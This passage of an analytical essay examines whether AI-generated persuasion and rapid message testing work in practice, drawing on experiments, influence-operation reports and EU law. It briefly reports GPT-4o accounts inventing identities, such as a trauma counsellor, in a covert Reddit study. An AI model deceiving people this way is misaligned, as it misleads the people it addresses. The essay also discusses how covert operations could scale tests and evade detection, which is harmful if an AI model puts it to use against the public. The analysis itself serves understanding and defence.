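A company that wanted to please its users as well as persuade them would face a conflict. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the original covert reply higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply mentioned basic income. Selection for user approval would therefore tend to remove forceful political arguments.

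### The dispute over real-world effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already volunteered their attention. Tadepalli's evidence comes mostly from the US midterm elections of November 2026. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who stayed had moved by 13 points, roughly the models' effect in the experiments, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been at most about 0.04 points.

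Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Many things affect an election, though, and they could easily have hidden a small effect of the ads in Republicans' favor. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of five operations reached a substantial real audience. The 2024 report can't show what later models can do.

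Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. Persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with language models, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. The saving is a quarter to a half, although a model can write the messages for almost nothing. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

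In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, but also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, because researchers have to treat participants ethically.

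Zurich researchers ran a covert test on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Accounts run by GPT-4o did better than about 98% of human users, sometimes by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. When OpenAI had contractors rate similar arguments, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The Zurich test is evidence that models can persuade people outside the laboratory, but the forum's users had already asked for arguments. The result is also hard to check because the researchers dropped the study after a backlash.

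The best reply to the sceptics is that a search can also find text that attracts more attention, as Meta's did with email open rates. But if the campaign's 1.7% reply rate rose by as much as Meta's gain, about 45%, more than 97% of voters would still not reply. Search would help most where people already have some reason to pay attention, as the charity's supporters do.

A second reply concerns future systems. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) counts building long relationships, leading movements and changing what people expect others to do as forms of persuasion. Campaign texts and 14-minute chats hardly test these. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) adds that a model could become very persuasive without tricks, just by finding actions that benefit both sides and presenting true evidence for them. These are reasons not to treat the 2026 results as a permanent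 limit, but they don't show that the limit has moved.

### Audiences that learn

People can notice persuasion even when it hardly moves them. In the field experiment, users of the covert chatbot were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say it was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Their use did not fall detectably during the eight weeks, so this is only an early sign of resistance.

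Warnings have mixed effects. Velez and colleagues cite a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which models were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased, and one by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people from political persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Telling people what a message is meant to do may be more useful than telling them who wrote it.

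Knowing that a persuader is an AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

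Audiences may also be unable to learn from errors they don't notice. In the conversations with expert persuaders and models, participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Some people may protect themselves by distrusting arguments in general. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes the suggestion that most people may already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". Such distrust would make honest appeals harder too.

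Repetition can also weaken a message. In a 1979 study by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, agreement with a message rose over the first few hearings and then fell. Advertisers call the decline wear-out. A formula can wear out as well as a single text, because a supporter who opens "You won't believe who slept here last night" and finds an ordinary appeal has less reason to open the next message with a similar line. Publishers' worries about clickbait suggest that they expect something similar, but don't show how quickly the returns fall.

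### Improving every week without getting further ahead

Suppose the charity's best line has an advantage over a plain subject line that never changes. Each week, the search adds *g* percentage points to this advantage, and supporters' growing familiarity removes a fraction *δ* of it:

next week's advantage = (1 − *δ*) × this week's advantage + *g*

The advantage stops growing when it reaches *g*/*δ*, because the weekly loss then equals the weekly gain. With groups of 1,000, the earlier illustrative figures give a weekly gain of 0.95 points for guided variation and 0.45 for blind variation. The table adds an invented wear-out rate of 10% a week.

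| Weeks of search (illustrative) | Guided advantage, in points | Blind advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

After a year, the guided search still finds a line every week that beats the old one by almost a point, but its advantage over a plain line has stopped growing. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, in which constant improvement is needed just to keep the same position. A charity that added up its weekly gains over 50 weeks would claim an improvement of 47.5 points, five times the real one. If it stopped searching, it would lose half of its advantage in about seven weeks.

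In this example, the faster search keeps a higher level only because supporters tire of both kinds of subject line at the same rate. If they tired of the guided lines at 21% a week, perhaps because the model used the same few formulas, the guided advantage would also settle at 4.5 points. Halving the wear-out rate would raise the level as much as doubling the weekly gain. The charity might find it easier to halve the rate, by sending fewer emails or making sure each one contains what its subject line led readers to expect.

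## Estimated time per round in four settings

Whether a search can stay ahead of its audience's boredom depends partly on how long each round takes. A rough estimate is

time per round = (variants × people per variant) / (people reached per day) + waiting time for the outcome + time to write new variants

The first term is the time it takes to collect reactions. The second is the delay before the outcome happens, such as a purchase a week later. A language model can cut the third term from days to minutes. It may also reduce the number of rounds, and screening by a simulated audience can leave fewer versions to test. But it doesn't change how many readers are needed to test ten versions or how long customers take to decide.

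### Four estimates

The table compares four organisations that each test ten versions. Three count clicks and want to distinguish a 2.0% click rate from a 2.2% one, which takes 78,400 views per version by the earlier rule of thumb. The fourth, a political campaign, wants to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in opinion, which takes 6,400 respondents per version. Staff need two days to write ten versions, while a model needs an hour, including a quick check by a person. The writing times and the reach of the advertiser and the campaign are invented.

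| Setting (illustrative) | Reach | Collecting reactions | Round if staff write | Round if a model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser on a large platform | 1 million views a day | 0.8 days | 2.8 days | 0.8 days |
| News publisher | 2.9 million views a day | 0.3 days | 2.3 days | 0.3 days |
| Campaign using survey panels | 10,000 respondents a week | 45 days | 47 days | 45 days |
| Covert influence operation | 20,000 views a day | 39 days | 41 days | 39 days |

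Faster writing makes the publisher's rounds about seven times as fast and the advertiser's about three times as fast, but it saves the campaign and the covert operation less than 5% of their time. Needing fewer rounds shortens the search by the same proportion in all four settings. If guided variation took five rounds instead of 20, as in the charity's first example, the campaign's search would take 32 weeks instead of 128, which could determine whether it finishes before an election.

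The advertiser is limited by its budget, because the platform has far more users than the test needs. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026. If Meta itself ran the test on 1% of them, with one view each, it would have enough views in about half an hour, although the people online in any half-hour may not be typical. An advertiser that counts purchases within a week has to wait for that week to pass, so its round takes 7.8 days.

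The publisher's figure is Upworthy's total traffic between 2013 and 2015, and a single article gets much less. Upworthy's headline tests averaged about 15,700 views each, so testing ten versions of one headline would take as much traffic as the tests for 50 articles. A publisher can't refine one headline for many rounds before the story gets old, but it can learn patterns that carry over to the next article.

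The campaign's round would cost $160,000 at $2.50 a respondent. It would also be about 19 times as large as the average experiment in the Swayable archive, so few campaigns would run one. Asking respondents again a month later, to see whether the opinion lasted, would lengthen the round to 75 days.

For the covert operation, the table assumes ten posts a day with 2,000 views each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports roughly that many views for one Telegram post from a Russian state-media operation. At that rate, the test would take 39 days to get the 784,000 views it needs. Even that may be too optimistic, because the operation could run out of people to show posts to. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation linked to a dozen Telegram channels, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Together the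 channels had at most about 240,000 followers, spread over five countries. A Telegram channel also shows every follower the same post, so an operator who tried different wording in different channels couldn't easily tell the effect of the wording from the difference between audiences.

All four could run smaller tests if they accepted less certainty. With about 7,000 views or 570 respondents per version, the better of two versions would come out ahead 80% of the time. Collecting reactions would then take 35 minutes for the publisher, under two hours for the advertiser, three and a half days for the covert operation and four days for the campaign. Writing speed matters more in such small tests, and a model would shorten the covert operation's round from 5.5 days to 3.5.

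### Millions of small experiments

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to engagement in real time and need little human oversight. They write that with "sufficient signals", swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a university press release from UBC News, says without that condition that swarms can run millions of such tests.

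The condition is hard to meet. A million tests of two versions, with 78,400 views per version, would require 157 billion views, or about 44 for every daily user of Meta's apps. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments per hour. Even one thousand tests of this size per hour would require 3.8 billion views a day.

Using 100 views per version would reduce the total for a million tests to 200 million views. At 20,000 views a day, the covert operation would still need 27 years. Each test would also be barely better than chance, picking a 2.2% version over a 2.0% version about 54% of the time.

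A swarm could still learn from such tests by pooling them. If 784 of these tests each compared an appeal that contains a number with one that doesn't, together they would measure the average effect of including a number about as precisely as one test with 78,400 views per version. But they would need just as many readers. Splitting an audience into more tests lets a swarm study more questions, with less evidence on each. Written replies could help, since a reply can provide more information than a click, though it is unclear how many views one reply could replace.

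A swarm could gain more by increasing its reach. Thousands of convincing personas that joined existing communities might show test messages to many more people per day, which would reduce the first term of the formula. The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation suggests that this is hard. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite it to illustrate how cost and slow iteration limit operations run by people, but faster rewriting would not have helped much if the new versions had gone to the same 1%.

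Swarms of this kind are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, describes a level of automation at which agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement. It concludes that the components are emerging, but that no one has yet shown that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are widely used.

### How many people real operations reach

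Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations that used its model Claude, and most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. A French advertising agency, for example, ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little visible response. Writing faster would not have shortened the network's rounds, because it already had plenty of text but hardly any readers.

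Some operations were also poorly set up to learn from their audience. One man in Bangladesh used a program to fabricate news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three stories, and a second script to schedule videos a month ahead. Unless he changed the queue, viewers' reactions could affect only videos that came out at least a month later. A Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian politics managed about a thousand fake accounts, and its dashboards tracked the likes and views that these accounts generated. An operator who selected text by those totals would be measuring the fake accounts' activity rather than real readers' reactions.

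The operations that reached more people mostly did so through an existing audience. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media broadcast the material on radio or television. In some cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), engagement seemed to depend mainly on how popular the posting accounts already were, and the use of AI-generated content was not decisive.

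OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes the most successful recent case. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators also forged leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a scale from one, for content confined to a single community, to six.

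This operation shows that covert campaigns can reach a real audience, but there is no sign that this one did so by repeatedly testing its text. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign content.

The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though the number who read the articles is unknown. The operators also posted social media comments, which ChatGPT wrote in batches, but these drew few likes, views or replies. The articles appeared over about 15 months, or fewer than seven a month. If the operators had measured success by whether editors accepted an article, they would have had very few results to learn from.

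These cases aren't a representative sample of covert operations. AI companies see only the operators who use their models and get caught, and the companies stopped some of these operators before they gained an audience. A more capable group could run a downloadable model on its own computers and never appear in such a report. Reaching an audience is also only a first step toward influencing it, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

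### What platforms could do to slow a search

A platform decides how many people see a test, when the results arrive and how precise they are. The table shows how three steps a platform could take would change the earlier estimates when a model writes the text.

| Measure (illustrative) | Advertiser's round | Covert operation's round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 days | 39 days |
| At most 100,000 test views a day | 7.9 days | 39 days |
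| Results arrive a week late | 7.8 days | 46 days |
| Two-day review of new versions | 2.8 days | 41 days |

The limit on test views and the delay make the advertiser's rounds more than nine times as long, but they have little or no effect on the covert operation, which is already slow. An operator with many fake accounts could spread a test across them to stay under the limit, and would be unlikely to submit its text for an honest review. These measures are therefore better for slowing large, openly run searches for text that gets engagement than for stopping foreign propaganda.

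Less precise results would weaken selection without delaying it. Suppose the platform added a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, to every click rate it reported. With 78,400 views per version, the advertiser's chance of picking the 2.2% version over the 2.0% version would fall from 99.8% to 90%. More views couldn't raise that chance above 92%, because they don't reduce the added error. To do better than that, the advertiser would have to repeat the test and average the reports.

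The platform would still have the exact figures. Meta could keep training its ad-writing models on them while advertisers worked with blurred ones, so a rule that covered only outside customers would not affect the best-equipped search for persuasive text. The rule would also make it harder for a health agency to find out which vaccination reminder works.

Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits of the monitoring. Removing fake accounts lengthens an operation's rounds, because the operation then reaches fewer people per day. Testing many versions at once can also expose an operation. On 11 September 2025, the French agency's websites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions, and Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordination. Schroeder and colleagues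 expect operators to respond by varying their timing and wording more. They add that platforms have a reason to tolerate fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A false subject line such as "Your payment has failed" is therefore not automatically illegal under the Act. A £9 donation made by mistake might not count as significant harm, but a scam that emptied people's bank accounts probably would. Consumer protection and fraud laws can apply to smaller losses.

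The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, so it could cover a deceptive line that a charity kept only because people opened it. However, Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Act as referring to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so a defendant might argue that a line selected this way was not purposefully deceptive. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the point because they are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

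Ordinary testing remains legal. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines don't treat AI-personalised advertising as inherently manipulative if it complies with the ban and with data protection, consumer and platform law. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* also mentions an exclusion for research, testing and development. But that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to justify trying manipulative ads on the public.

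The Digital Services Act regulates platforms and sets no limit on the number or size of A/B tests. Its ban on deceptive design covers a platform's own interface, such as buttons and menus, but not an advertiser's wording. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

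An advertiser with rounds of 0.8 days could complete about 440 of them between two annual audits. An auditor could not check every winning text, but could examine what the platform's systems select for and whether anything screens out deceptive versions. The Act constrains covert operators less, since they already use VPNs to evade OpenAI's block on users in Russia, so it affects them mainly through what platforms detect and remove.

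Legal review can slow honest organisations too. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* advises that marketing tools designed to increase persuasion need careful legal evaluation. If a lawyer took two days to review each batch, the advertiser would lose all the time it had saved by letting a model write. The charity could fit the review into its weekly schedule, but might not be able to afford it. It could instead ask a lawyer once to approve the kinds of claim its model may make, then seek further advice only when a promising line goes beyond them.
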